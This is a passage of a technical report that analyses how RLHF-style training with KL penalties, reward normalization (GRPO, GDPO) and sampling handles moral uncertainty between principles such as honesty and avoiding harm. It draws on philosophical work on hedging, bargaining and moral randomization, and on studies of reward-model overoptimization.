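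One of their examples compares two utilitarian theories, one that counts only humans and one that counts all sentient creatures. Consider an empty world, a world with 100 humans, and a world with 100 humans and 800 animals. The first theory values these at 0, 100 and 100, and the second at 0, 100 and 500. Both theories assign the same value to a human life. But if the three worlds count equally, the second theory's standard deviation is about 4.6 times as large, so after normalization a human life counts about 4.6 times less under the second theory than under the first. A person who came to believe that animals matter would have to conclude that humans matter less than she had thought.

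Normalizing each prompt separately can also remove differences in score range between prompts. A question on which honesty scores run from 9.9 to 10 then gives honesty as much influence as one on which they run from 0 to 10. A fixed β_i, or an average over situations, preserves these differences within a principle but still removes any overall difference between principles.

So whether to normalize depends on whether the scores share a scale. If r_1 and r_2 are the choiceworthiness of each response on a shared scale, as this report has assumed, normalization replaces correct weights with incorrect ones. If the scores come from two unrelated reward models, dividing by the spread is a defensible guess, and probably a better one than keeping the models' original units.

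### Normalizing each reward during training

Some recent training methods make this guess automatically. GRPO adds up each response's rewards, then normalizes the total within the group of responses sampled for that prompt. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) objects that this loses information. If a group has two responses scored on two pass-or-fail tests, and one response fails both, the other gets the same training signal whether it passes one test or both.

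Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group before weighting and adding them. It then normalizes again across the whole batch to keep the numbers in a stable range. In their experiments on tool use, mathematics and code, GDPO consistently did better than GRPO, with up to 6.3% higher accuracy on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a model that searches for information, with a weighted sum of normalized rewards and a single KL coefficient. In such a system, the normalization rather than β sets the exchange rate between rewards.

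GDPO is close to variance voting within each prompt, with the current policy as the measure, so it has the same problem when there are only two options. If training has made C rare and a group consists of four copies of A and four of B, then A normalizes to +1 and B to −1 on honesty, and the signs are reversed on avoiding harm. With the credences as weights, A gets 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and B gets −0.2, so training pushes the model towards A. GRPO adds the rewards before normalizing, so it compares 6.0 for A with 7.6 for B and pushes the model towards B.

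By the standard of expected choiceworthiness, GRPO, the older method, does better here than GDPO. GRPO loses the size of the stakes on a prompt but keeps the ranking by R, which GDPO can lose. Vojnovic and Yun show that in the extreme case of groups of two, GRPO's training signal depends only on which response has the higher reward. With GDPO and groups of two, each principle would contribute a signal of fixed size, so avoiding harm could never outweigh honesty, however bad the harm.

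The normalization also gives rare events more weight. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training agents to care for people with dementia, describes this as a way to ensure that safety violations influence training even when their scores vary little. If one response in a group of eight commits a violation, its score is 2.65 standard deviations from the mean, but if four do, each score is only one standard deviation away. Giving rare violations extra weight may be good engineering, but these numbers are the same whether the violation is trivial or fatal.

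Liu and colleagues report another obstacle to treating training weights as credences. When one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights are. They address this by counting the easy reward only if the harder one passes a threshold. In the family secret case, if harm avoidance counted only when honesty scored at least 9, B would lose its 7 points for avoiding harm. Its weighted sum would fall from 7.6 to 4.8, below A's 6.0. This threshold gives honesty a strict priority that a credence of 0.6 doesn't support.

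Subtracting only the mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, preserves both the exchange rate and the stakes. Vojnovic and Yun show that this change, together with the standard KL penalty, makes the softened policy GRPO's target again. However, when Liu and colleagues tried GRPO without the standard deviation on tool use, the model matched GDPO's gains in correctness but failed to learn the required output format.

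## Hedging between moral theories

People use the word "hedging" for two different responses to moral uncertainty. One is compromise, which means choosing an option that several theories rate well, so as to avoid a grave wrong by the standards of any of them. The other is diversification, which means dividing a resource among theories so that each directs part of it. A person who gives up meat because eating it might be seriously wrong is compromising. A donor who gives 60% of her budget to one theory's favourite charity and 40% to another's is diversifying. (Spreading probability might also protect against mistakes in the reward models, but that is a separate question.)

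### Compromise

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate compromise with the example of Rebecca, who thinks a good life is equally likely to consist of pleasure or self-realization. She can choose a decadent life with little self-realization, a life of seclusion and study with almost no pleasure, or a middle path in which she gives up one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. They think she should hedge by taking the middle path.

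Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives numbers for a similar case. One option scores 10 on a theory with a credence of 0.51 and −10 on its rival, a second option does the reverse, and a third scores 9 on both. Their expected choiceworthiness is 0.2, −0.2 and 9. As with Susan's vial, summing the weighted scores is enough to select the compromise. Tossing a coin between the first two options would bring back the risk of a −10, which the compromise avoids.

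In the family secret case, B is the compromise and already has the highest summed reward. Softening moves probability from B to A, which scores 0 on avoiding harm, and to C, which scores 0 on honesty.

| Policy | Average on honesty | Average on avoiding harm | Chance of a response that scores 0 on one principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 8.00 | 7.00 | 0% |
| β = 0.5 | 8.38 | 5.63 | 19.8% |
| β = 1 | 8.77 | 3.41 | 56.4% |
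| β = 2 | 8.34 | 2.85 | 76.1% |

At β = 1, more than half of users get a response that scores lowest under one of the two principles. That share shrinks as β falls, so in this example a higher temperature leads to less compromise between the principles.

Some philosophers reject this kind of hedging. In *Against Moral Hedging*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) offers a counterexample to maximizing expected moral value and to a larger family of rules. He suggests that the maximizing rule fails because it falsely assumes that moral value can be meaningfully compared between theories. If he is right, the objection also applies to the softened policy, which exponentiates the same sum.

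Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, replies that some comparisons are possible. In his example, Clara is sure that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does. The theory on which both have value includes an exchange rate between them, and Clara's two theories agree about the value of pleasure. She can therefore count pleasure in full and discount beauty according to how much she doubts that it has value. Tarsney argues that if comparisons are sometimes possible, their failure in other cases is no reason to give up hedging altogether. This is a good answer to Nissan-Rozen's diagnosis, though a counter-example can still be sound when the explanation of why it works is wrong.

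The family secret may be as favourable a case as Clara's. A user might be certain that harm matters and 60% confident that honesty matters in its own right. Clara's method would then give avoiding harm a weight of 1 and honesty 0.6. The sums become 6.0 for A, 11.8 for B and 10.0 for C, so B still has the highest.

### Splitting in proportion to credence

The best-known practical example of diversification is charitable giving. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a case called Torn Up, in which Jane is giving away her fortune. She should fund deworming pills for distant children according to one moral theory, and local soup kitchens according to another. Their intuition is that she should split the money in proportion to her credence in each theory, which they call Proportionality. They note that some philanthropists giving away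 billions of dollars seem to follow it.

The maximizing rule disagrees. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in the theory that favours deworming, on which a dollar does five times as much for deworming as for soup kitchens. On the other theory, the ratio is reversed. If d% of the money goes to deworming, its choiceworthiness on the two theories is

5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d

d + 5(100 − d) = 500 − 4d

and its expected choiceworthiness is

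0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

Every extra dollar for deworming raises the total, so the rule sends everything there and scores 340. The proportional split scores 308.

A split is uniquely best only if returns diminish, and it matches Jane's credences only if they diminish at the right rate. If each theory values only its own charity, the best split is exactly 60 to 40 when value grows with the logarithm of the money, but about 69 to 31 when it grows with the square root. Kaczmarek and colleagues accept that the maximizing rule supports Proportionality only by coincidence, and count this against the rule.

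It is hard to say how far to trust the intuition behind Proportionality. Lloyd acknowledges that people split their savings in a similar way for bad reasons. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their money in bonds, while those offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths in stocks. He reports that his intuition about charity holds up better on reflection. Kaczmarek and colleagues also argue that a rule for moral uncertainty should select the best compromise between theories, whereas the maximizing rule selects the best gamble.

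### What determines the softened policy's shares

Even if Proportionality is correct, the softened policy doesn't follow it. In a single conversation the user sees only one response, so there is nothing to divide, and if that response is A, avoiding harm gets no share.

Over many conversations, the frequencies do look like a portfolio. In the family secret case, honesty ranks A highest and avoiding harm ranks C highest, so shares in proportion to credence would mean three of A for every two of C. At β = 1, the softened policy gives nearly 15 of A for every one of C. The odds are

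π_β(A) / π_β(C) = (0.6 / 0.3) × exp(2/β)

This is above 2 at every temperature, so no β produces odds of 3 to 2. The credences affect the odds only through R, which also depends on the size of the scores. The odds also depend on the reference probabilities.

The mismatch occurs even if the reference model gives each of Jane's charities the same probability. Suppose the model recommends one charity per conversation. The expected choiceworthiness per dollar is 3.4 for deworming and 2.6 for soup kitchens. Setting β to about 1.97 makes the softened policy recommend deworming 60% of the time, as Proportionality would. But if the scores on both theories doubled, deworming's share would rise to 69%, even though the credences hadn't changed.

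If Jane instead became certain of the theory that favours deworming, the policy would still recommend soup kitchens in about 12% of conversations, even though there would be no moral uncertainty left to hedge against.

### Compromise as the aim

Splitting in proportion to credence can also fail by the standards of every theory involved. In another of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours adding happy people, and anti-natalism, which opposes creating people. If she divides her money between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Both theories would prefer her to spend it all on malaria nets. If f, c and m are the shares for fertility, contraception and malaria, the scores on the two theories are

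10f − 10c + 3m

−10f + 10c + 3m

Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a representative for each theory, who owns a share of the money equal to Jane's credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares separately or make a deal that both prefer. Here they agree to spend everything on malaria nets. The maximizing rule gives the same result, because the average of the two scores is 3m. A softened policy that picked one charity per conversation at β = 1, starting from equal probabilities, would pick malaria nets 91% of the time. In the other 9% of conversations, it would fund fertility and contraception equally often, and those donations would cancel out.

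Lloyd's property-rights theory also treats moral theories as owners, which can trade Jane's working hours as well as her money. When a choice can't be divided, he uses a lottery that gives each theory a fair chance of deciding it. This raises the separate question of moral randomization.

In bargaining theories like these, compromise is itself the aim. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, examine a version that chooses the option or lottery with the highest value of

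Π (u_i − d_i)^(w_i)

Here u_i is the average choiceworthiness on theory i, and d_i is the value u_i would take if the bargaining failed. Since the bargaining is only a metaphor, nobody can observe it failing, and the paper considers several possibilities for what failure would look like.

Without a deal, each theory might get its lowest available score, which is 0 for both principles in the family secret case. Always giving B then scores 8^0.6 × 7^0.4 = 7.58, higher than any other response or lottery. The softened policy at β = 1 scores 6.01. Alternatively, a random dictator might decide, which would give honesty an average of 6 and avoiding harm an average of 4. The softened policy gives avoiding harm only 3.41, so the representative for avoiding harm would do better by refusing the deal.

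Bargaining sometimes calls for randomness. If the credence in honesty were 0.9 and failure to agree meant a score of 0 on both principles, the bargaining rule would choose A and B with equal probability, while the maximizing rule would always choose A. But the bargaining rule would never mix A with C, because moving probability from both to B can improve the result for both principles. For example, in the softened policy at β = 1, moving 14.3 percentage points from A and 3.6 from C to B would leave the average score for honesty at 8.77 and raise the average for avoiding harm from 3.41 to 4.30.

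Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise two points that matter for a model answering many people. First, if the theories' scores are linear in the money spent, their bargaining rule rates splitting a donation 60 to 40 between two charities and giving it all to one, chosen at random with those odds, as equally good. They doubt that people who want to split a donation would be just as happy with the random choice, though Lloyd isn't sure he shares this reaction. Second, they object to the defence that random choices by many people add up to a split across the population. They say this uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem, and that the two should be kept separate.

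The second problem is that the bargaining rule's verdict depends on which decisions one considers together. Suppose Jenny has equal credence in two theories and must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. If she considers the choices separately, the rule requires her to toss a fair coin for each, which gives an average score of 0 on both theories. If she considers them together, it requires her to let the two die and donate to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 on both. A fresh lottery in every conversation can miss such a compromise. Under the maximizing rule, Jenny reaches it even if she makes the choices separately, because the scores for the two choices add up. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer at least one version of maximizing to their bargaining theory.

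### When variety has value

Diversifying can raise expected choiceworthiness if returns diminish. They do in Susan's case, because her human patient would gain almost nothing from the second half of the vial.

For a language model, returns would have to diminish across conversations, so that the thousandth copy of some advice was worth less than the first. This is hard to believe in the family secret case, because B is just as good for one family whatever the model tells other families. It is more plausible for advice about which charities to support, because a charity can run out of useful ways to spend money. It also makes sense when one user asks for several suggestions.

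To see what follows, write s_y for the share of conversations that get response y, and suppose that repetition carries a cost:

V = Σ s_y R(y) − 2 Σ s_y²

With the scores from the family secret case, the best shares are 30% for A, 70% for B and none for C, which gives V = 5.96. Always giving B yields 5.60. The softened policy at β = 1 yields 5.69, which is slightly better than always giving B, but only by accident.

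The KL penalty would correctly represent how repetition reduces value only if the value of giving a response once more fell by β log 2 each time the response's share of conversations doubled, starting from its reference probability. A would then have to be given in 60% of conversations before the value of repeating it had fallen as far as B's would at 10%. There is no reason to expect repetition to reduce value in this way.

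A developer who wants variety should include it in a reward for the whole set of responses and choose the responses together. If the model instead drew three responses independently from the softened policy at β = 1, all three would be the same in 23% of cases.

### Risk aversion over many conversations

In a single conversation, risk aversion about choiceworthiness strengthens the case for B, so it isn't a reason to spread probability across responses. If utility is the square root of a response's score on the true theory, expected utility is 1.90 for A, 2.76 for B and 1.26 for C. B's lead over A is 45%, compared with 27% without risk aversion.

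In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao gives an argument for ignoring risk altogether over many decisions. In one example, an official can respond to a disease in two ways. One response has a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody, while the other, which a cautious official might prefer, is certain to save 400. Over 100 independent decisions like this, always taking the risky response has only a 2.8% chance of saving no more people than always taking the safe one.

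This is because the expected total grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. Building on a theorem by the economist Stephen Ross, Zhao argues that everyone except extraordinarily risk-averse people would prefer to maximize expected value throughout a long enough series of independent decisions, provided no single decision outweighs the rest. He adds that people should make each decision as part of the series they prefer. This supports ignoring risk about facts, such as how each user's relative will take the news.

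However, Zhao explains in a note that the argument doesn't extend to moral uncertainty. The true moral theory is the same in every decision, so the risks are not independent. A model that gives A in 1,000 conversations gets a total score of 10,000 if honesty is the true principle and 0 if avoiding harm is.

This leaves some room for diversification. Suppose B is unavailable, and a risk-averse developer's utility is the square root of the total score over 1,000 conversations. Always giving A has an expected utility of 60. The best mixture gives A 69% of the time and C 31%, for an expected utility of 72.1. The softened policy at β = 1 would give A 93.7% of the time, for an expected utility of about 68.1, so it would be a better hedge than always giving A but worse than the best mixture.

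With B available, the developer has no reason to mix. A policy of always giving B has a total score of 8,000 or 7,000, depending on which principle is true. Its expected utility is 87.1, compared with about 79.5 for the softened policy.

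## Robustness to errors in the reward models

We have so far assumed that the summed reward R is correct, but real reward models make errors. If they overrate B, a policy that always gives the top-scoring response, B, repeats the mistake in every conversation, while the softened policy at β = 1 makes it in 43.6% of them. Softening might therefore hedge against errors in the scores, and a theorem supports this.

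### A game against an imaginary adversary

*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) proves that maximizing reward minus a KL penalty is equivalent to a game in which the agent picks a policy and an imaginary adversary then lowers the rewards. The adversary incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the size of each reduction. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to tasks with many steps and restates the adversary's penalty as a fixed limit on what it may do. Both papers write the weight of the KL penalty as 1/β, but the formulas below write it as β.

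The adversary subtracts Δ(y) from the reward of each response, where a negative Δ(y) raises the reward. It may choose any Δ that satisfies

Σ π_ref(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1

Leaving every reward alone already gives exactly 1, so the adversary can lower one reward only by raising another.

To find the most damage it can do, call the left-hand side S and define q(y) = π_ref(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) / S, which is a probability distribution. Solving for Δ(y) and averaging over the agent's policy gives

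E_π[Δ] = β KL(π || π_ref) − β KL(π || q) + β log S

The last two terms are never positive under the limit. The adversary can therefore take away at most β KL(π || π_ref), and it does so by making q equal to π:

Δ(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

A policy's worst-case average reward is then E_π[R] − β KL(π || π_ref), which is J. The softened policy maximizes J, so it has the best worst case of any policy. (In Ortega and Lee's version, the adversary also subtracts a constant β log β from every reward. The constant doesn't affect the agent's choice, and it is zero at β = 1.)

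The worst alteration for the softened policy gives every response the same reward, β log Z.

| Response | Summed reward | Subtraction | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | −0.13 | 6.13 |
| B | 7.6 | 1.47 | 6.13 |
| C | 4.0 | −2.13 | 6.13 |

Ortega and Lee compare this to a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy leaves the other indifferent among the options they use.

The softened policy at β = 1 thus averages at least 6.13 under any permitted alteration. Always giving B guarantees only 5.30, because the adversary can subtract up to 2.30 from the score of a response that the reference model gives 10% of the time. Softening therefore raises the worst-case average reward by 0.83, but lowers the average by 0.97 if the scores are right.

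A lower β gives a higher guarantee, but against an adversary with a smaller set of permitted alterations to the reward. The guarantee is 5.86 at β = 2 and 6.56 at β = 0.5. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a grid world that earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the worst alteration lowers the reward for moving towards the pill and raises the reward for moving towards the water. With a weak penalty, the agent's policy is almost deterministic and is robust only to small alterations.

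### What the guarantee covers

This robustness would hedge against moral uncertainty only if the permitted alterations included the moral views that the developer takes seriously. But the limit on those alterations depends only on β and π_ref, not on the credences or the scores on each principle.

Suppose that avoiding harm is the only principle that matters. The true scores are then 0, 7 and 10, so the amounts subtracted from R are 6.0 for A, 0.6 for B and −6.0 for C. At β = 1, the sum that the limit caps at 1 is about 242. The softened policy averages 3.41, well below 6.13. If honesty is the only principle that matters, the sum is about 16.5, which also exceeds the limit. The guarantee therefore covers neither of the two views that the credences are split between.

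A higher β would not bring the first view within the limit. Because the exponential function is convex, a permitted alteration can never lower the reference model's average reward, and that average is 5.56 on the summed reward but 3.7 on avoiding harm alone. Relying on the hedge in effect means assuming that the reference model is at least as good as its scores suggest, which is an odd assumption for someone worried about moral error.

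Whether the guarantee covers a moral theory can also depend on where the theory's zero point is set, which is arbitrary. For example, adding 10 points to every score for avoiding harm changes no comparison between responses, but it lowers the sum used in the test from 242 to 0.6, which is within the limit.

If an adversary could choose which principle is true, a different policy would be best. Taking the scores at face value, always giving B guarantees an average of 7. Giving B in ten conversations out of eleven and C in the other guarantees 7.27, the highest average any policy can guarantee. Guarding against this adversary therefore justifies a little randomness between B and C, but it doesn't justify ever giving A.

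Even a simple mistake about one response can fall outside the limit. If B is really worth 5.6 and the other scores are right, the sum S is 1.64. The derivation above still gives a guarantee, but it is lower by β log S. Here the guarantee is 5.63, and the softened policy averages 5.75, slightly better than always giving B. But A is worth 6.0, so someone who suspected this mistake should always give A.

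### Distrust of the credences

A person might also distrust her credences. She might consider her 0.6 for honesty a guess and not want much to depend on it. Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity, and under some of their theories it can justify a lottery.

The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on the first urn. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains both attitudes. Someone who must bet on the second urn can toss a coin to choose the colour, which gives her a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

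*Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2006) describes a broad class of preferences that fit such behavior. The agent considers many probability distributions and calculates an option's expected utility under each one. It then adds a term that is larger for less plausible distributions, and judges the option by the lowest total. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2008) gives axioms for a special case due to the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, in which the added term is proportional to the distribution's KL divergence from a best guess.

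These multiplier preferences can be applied to moral theories. Let u_i be a policy's average score on theory i, let the credences w be the best guess, and let θ measure how much the agent trusts them. The value of the policy is

min over p of { Σ p_i u_i + θ KL(p || w) } = −θ log Σ w_i exp(−u_i/θ)

The mathematics resembles that of the softened policy, except that the divergence is between sets of credences rather than policies. At θ = 5, always giving A is worth 3.66, always giving B 7.58 and always giving C 2.12. The softened policy at β = 1 is worth 5.92. The value of always giving B falls only from 7.6 to 7.58 because B scores nearly the same on both principles. Always giving B is optimal unless θ is below about 0.72, when the best policy adds a little C but no A.

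Strzalecki shows that these preferences are indistinguishable from expected utility with extra risk aversion when the options involve no lotteries with known probabilities. This is consistent with the earlier result that risk aversion strengthens the case for B.

If B is unavailable, this agent benefits from a lottery. At θ = 5, giving A 60% of the time and C 40% is worth 5.10, compared with 3.66 for always giving A. The softened policy at β = 1 would give A 93.7% of the time, which is worth 4.05. It provides some hedging, but its probabilities don't depend on θ.

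Defenders of expected utility think that an agent should not have such preferences. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue in *The ambiguity aversion literature* that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behavior most economists would consider absurd, such as caring about irrelevant sunk costs or avoiding information. The lottery between A and C shows how an agent could come to avoid information. Before the draw, she values the lottery at 5.10. If she learns the result before acting on it, she has an option worth either 3.66 or 2.12. Both are worth less than the lottery, so she should be willing to pay not to find out, although the draw gives no evidence about whether honesty matters more than avoiding harm.

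Accepting ambiguity aversion doesn't settle whether randomizing helps, either. *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) makes the answer depend on how the unknown probabilities are determined. The agent believes they are determined partly before she randomizes and partly afterwards, so randomizing may remove only some of the ambiguity. Morality is presumably a favourable case, since the true theory is fixed before the draw. Even so, the argument supports a lottery chosen with the theories in mind, and the KL penalty doesn't choose one that way.

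### Optimizing a faulty reward too hard

Softening can help in practice even if no adversary chooses the reward models' errors. Hard optimization favors responses that the reward models overrate, so a softer policy can score lower on the learned rewards and still do better by the true standard. Researchers use the term over-optimization for the decline in true performance that results from optimizing too hard.

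Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a large "gold" reward model standing in for human judgment. They used its labels to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimized language models against those proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. For best-of-n sampling, they fitted the gain in gold score with

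d(a − bd), where d = √KL(π || π_ref)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The predicted gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. Fitted to samples of up to 1,000 responses, the formula correctly predicted results for samples of up to 60,000.

This is a reason to limit how far training moves the model, but not much reason to use a KL penalty to do it. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty, so adding the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

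In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) relate the useful distance to the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested the softened policy directly by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses to each of 128 prompts. The highest gold score grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation across their settings, for both softened policies and best-of-n sampling. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

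Their theoretical model has independent, normally distributed true rewards. In it, the gain over the reference model is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL budget and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise this ceiling. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a budget that grows like log(pM), so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. This is a principled way to choose how far to optimize, but it doesn't use credences in moral theories.

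Keeping the policy close to the reference model seems to protect against reward-model errors better than making it more random. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the KL penalty keeps the policy near the texts the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares this penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness without using a reference model. Well-tuned training with the KL penalty stayed close to the reference model and remained stable. With the entropy bonus, a model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimized severely at distances from the reference model where models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters did not immediately collapse, so distance alone doesn't predict over-optimization.

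The maximizing rule accounts for unreliable scores by correcting them. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the case where the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are both normally distributed. The expected true score then lies between the average and the proxy score, and it is closer to the average when the proxy is noisier. If noise makes up half the proxy's variance, the expected true score is half as far from the average as the proxy score is.

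In the family secret case, the reference average is 5.56. Suppose 90% of the variance in scores is real rather than error for A and C, which the reference model gives often, but only 15% is for B, which it seldom gives. The corrected scores are then 5.96 for A, 5.87 for B and 4.16 for C, so the rule always gives A. If the figure for B is 25% instead, its corrected score is 6.07 and the rule always gives B. Doubt about the reward models can therefore change which response is best, but neither case gives a reason to choose at random.

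A developer who can't correct individual scores may still get better results by raising β. This softening compensates only roughly for bad scores, and whether it helps depends on where the errors are. If the errors were simple noise, the true score would keep rising with the proxy score, so the decline in true score that Gao and colleagues observed must involve another kind of error.

### Errors too large for the penalty

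Softening doesn't protect against a sufficiently large error, because the softened policy weights responses by the exponential of their reward. Suppose a fifth response, E, is fluent nonsense with a true score of 0. The reference model gives it once in 10,000 conversations, and the reward models mistakenly score it 20. The softened policy then gives E in 99% of conversations at β = 1 and in 10.5% at β = 2.

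A tight cap on the KL divergence would keep E rare, since giving E 99% of the time takes about 9 nats. But more extreme errors can raise average reward even under a tight cap. Suppose the reference model gives a certain response once in a million conversations, and that response is mistakenly scored 10,000. A policy that gives it once in 1,000 conversations gains about 10 points of average reward while moving only 0.006 nats from the reference model, but its answers are almost never any better.

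*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a general version of this. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a high value falls more slowly than any exponential. If errors make the reference model's rewards heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, yet their true value is no better than the reference model's. The softened policy doesn't exist in this case, because Z is infinite at every β. Summing rewards doesn't avoid the problem, since a heavy upper tail in one principle's reward model normally gives the sum one too.

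*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that the softened policy's true value grows without limit as β falls to zero if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. In practice, the errors probably aren't independent of the true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that this is why Gao and colleagues saw true scores decline, even though the open reward models it tested seemed to have light-tailed errors.

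Those tests covered two reward models. With Starling 7B-alpha, the scores of 16,000 texts written by a version of Llama looked roughly normally distributed. The team also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A policy that gave the highest-scoring text it found 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward, so exploiting that text would not be worthwhile. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and future reward models might have heavier tails.

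Bounding the rewards prevents this problem. If no summed score could exceed 10, the softened policy at β = 1 would give E only 0.5% of the time. But a bound can hide real differences in value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a stock-trading agent that would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account if its rewards were clipped. Similarly, a bounded moral reward model could give two responses the same maximum score even if one saved a thousand times as many lives as the other.

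## Sampling as moral randomization

Sometimes a person ought to choose by lot. Suppose two patients need the same kidney equally urgently and have waited equally long. A doctor saves one life whether she picks a patient herself or tosses a coin, but the coin gives both patients a chance. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a case with this structure to argue that social choices need not obey the independence axiom. The philosopher John Broome later explained the coin's appeal by arguing that fairness requires satisfying equal claims equally. Both patients have an equal claim to the kidney, and because it can't be divided, giving them equal chances is the closest the doctor can come to satisfying both claims equally.

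If the softened policy's randomness had a justification like this, its shortfall might be acceptable. But in the family secret case no two people are competing for the same good, so a defender of the lottery has to say whose claims it serves. One answer is that it serves the claims of the moral theories themselves.

### Drawing a theory

The simplest lottery over theories is the random dictator, which draws one theory with probability equal to the credence in it and takes the option that theory ranks highest. In the family secret case, it picks A 60% of the time and C 40%. The forum post *Sortition Model of Moral Uncertainty* proposes the same rule for everyday life. In its example, a person has 68.58% credence in total utilitarianism, 30.42% in average utilitarianism and 1% in Kantian ethics. She lays the theories out along a line from 0 to 100, starting with the least likely, and draws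 a random number. If she draws 31, she acts on average utilitarianism until the next draw, perhaps the following day.

This rule needs no common scale, because it uses only each theory's top-ranked option. A theory with 51% credence can't prevail over one with 49% every time, and no theory gains influence by implying that the stakes are enormous. The rule also works for discrete choices, where, as Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge, dividing resources in proportion to credence gives no guidance.

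Newberry and Ord (2021) propose a more sophisticated version in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and then use proportional chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a small group might win, so a majority has a reason to offer it concessions.

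In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of pigs matters too but not that of clams, 10% that all animals' welfare matters, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. Under random dictatorship, she would eat pork pie 40% of the time. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to agree on lentil curry, which is the first choice of few delegates but which none strongly opposes.

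The same procedure settles the family secret case. B scores higher under both principles than a random dictator would on average, so all the delegates vote for B and the lottery is certain to select it.

Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can choose compromises that the maximizing rule would reject whatever the credences and exchange rate. Such compromises score lower on both theories than some lottery between the extremes does on average. But delegates who care only about averages would reject them too. If B scored just 4.5 on each principle, honesty's delegates would prefer the draw, which gives them 6. The parliament can accept such compromises only if its delegates dislike risk.

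A draw can also select an option that almost every delegate opposes. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord suggest letting the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, then enacting the option with the most votes. Expecting a lottery encourages the delegates to compromise. Real politicians would soon notice that no lottery takes place, but one can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. The softened policy includes a draw but no bargaining beforehand to improve the options.

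### What goes wrong with repeated draws

A commenter on the sortition post describes a game with two envelopes, one containing $10 and the other fake money. A player pays $1 for either envelope and then has 100 chances to switch, at $1 each. She is 55% confident in one envelope. If she buys and keeps that one, she gains $4.50 on average. If she instead chooses an envelope at random at each chance to switch, with probabilities matching her credences, she switches about 49.5 times and loses about $45 on average. Buying and keeping the less likely envelope would still be far better. The moral version replaces the fee with a minor wrong that every theory condemns, so a person who keeps choosing at random commits dozens of them.

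Another commenter replies that the stakes in real moral choices vary from one draw to the next, and that some inconsistency may be worth accepting to avoid fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence dominates because the stakes would be huge if it were true. The reply may be right for unrelated choices, but it is harder to accept when the choices belong to one project, as when a model advises the same family several times.

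A parliament that treats decisions separately can miss compromises between them, as the bargaining rule did in Jenny's case. Newberry and Ord concede that considering all of a person's decisions at once would be intractable. When the option with the most votes wins, the parliament's choices can also form a cycle. With three equally credible theories, it may choose one option over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first.

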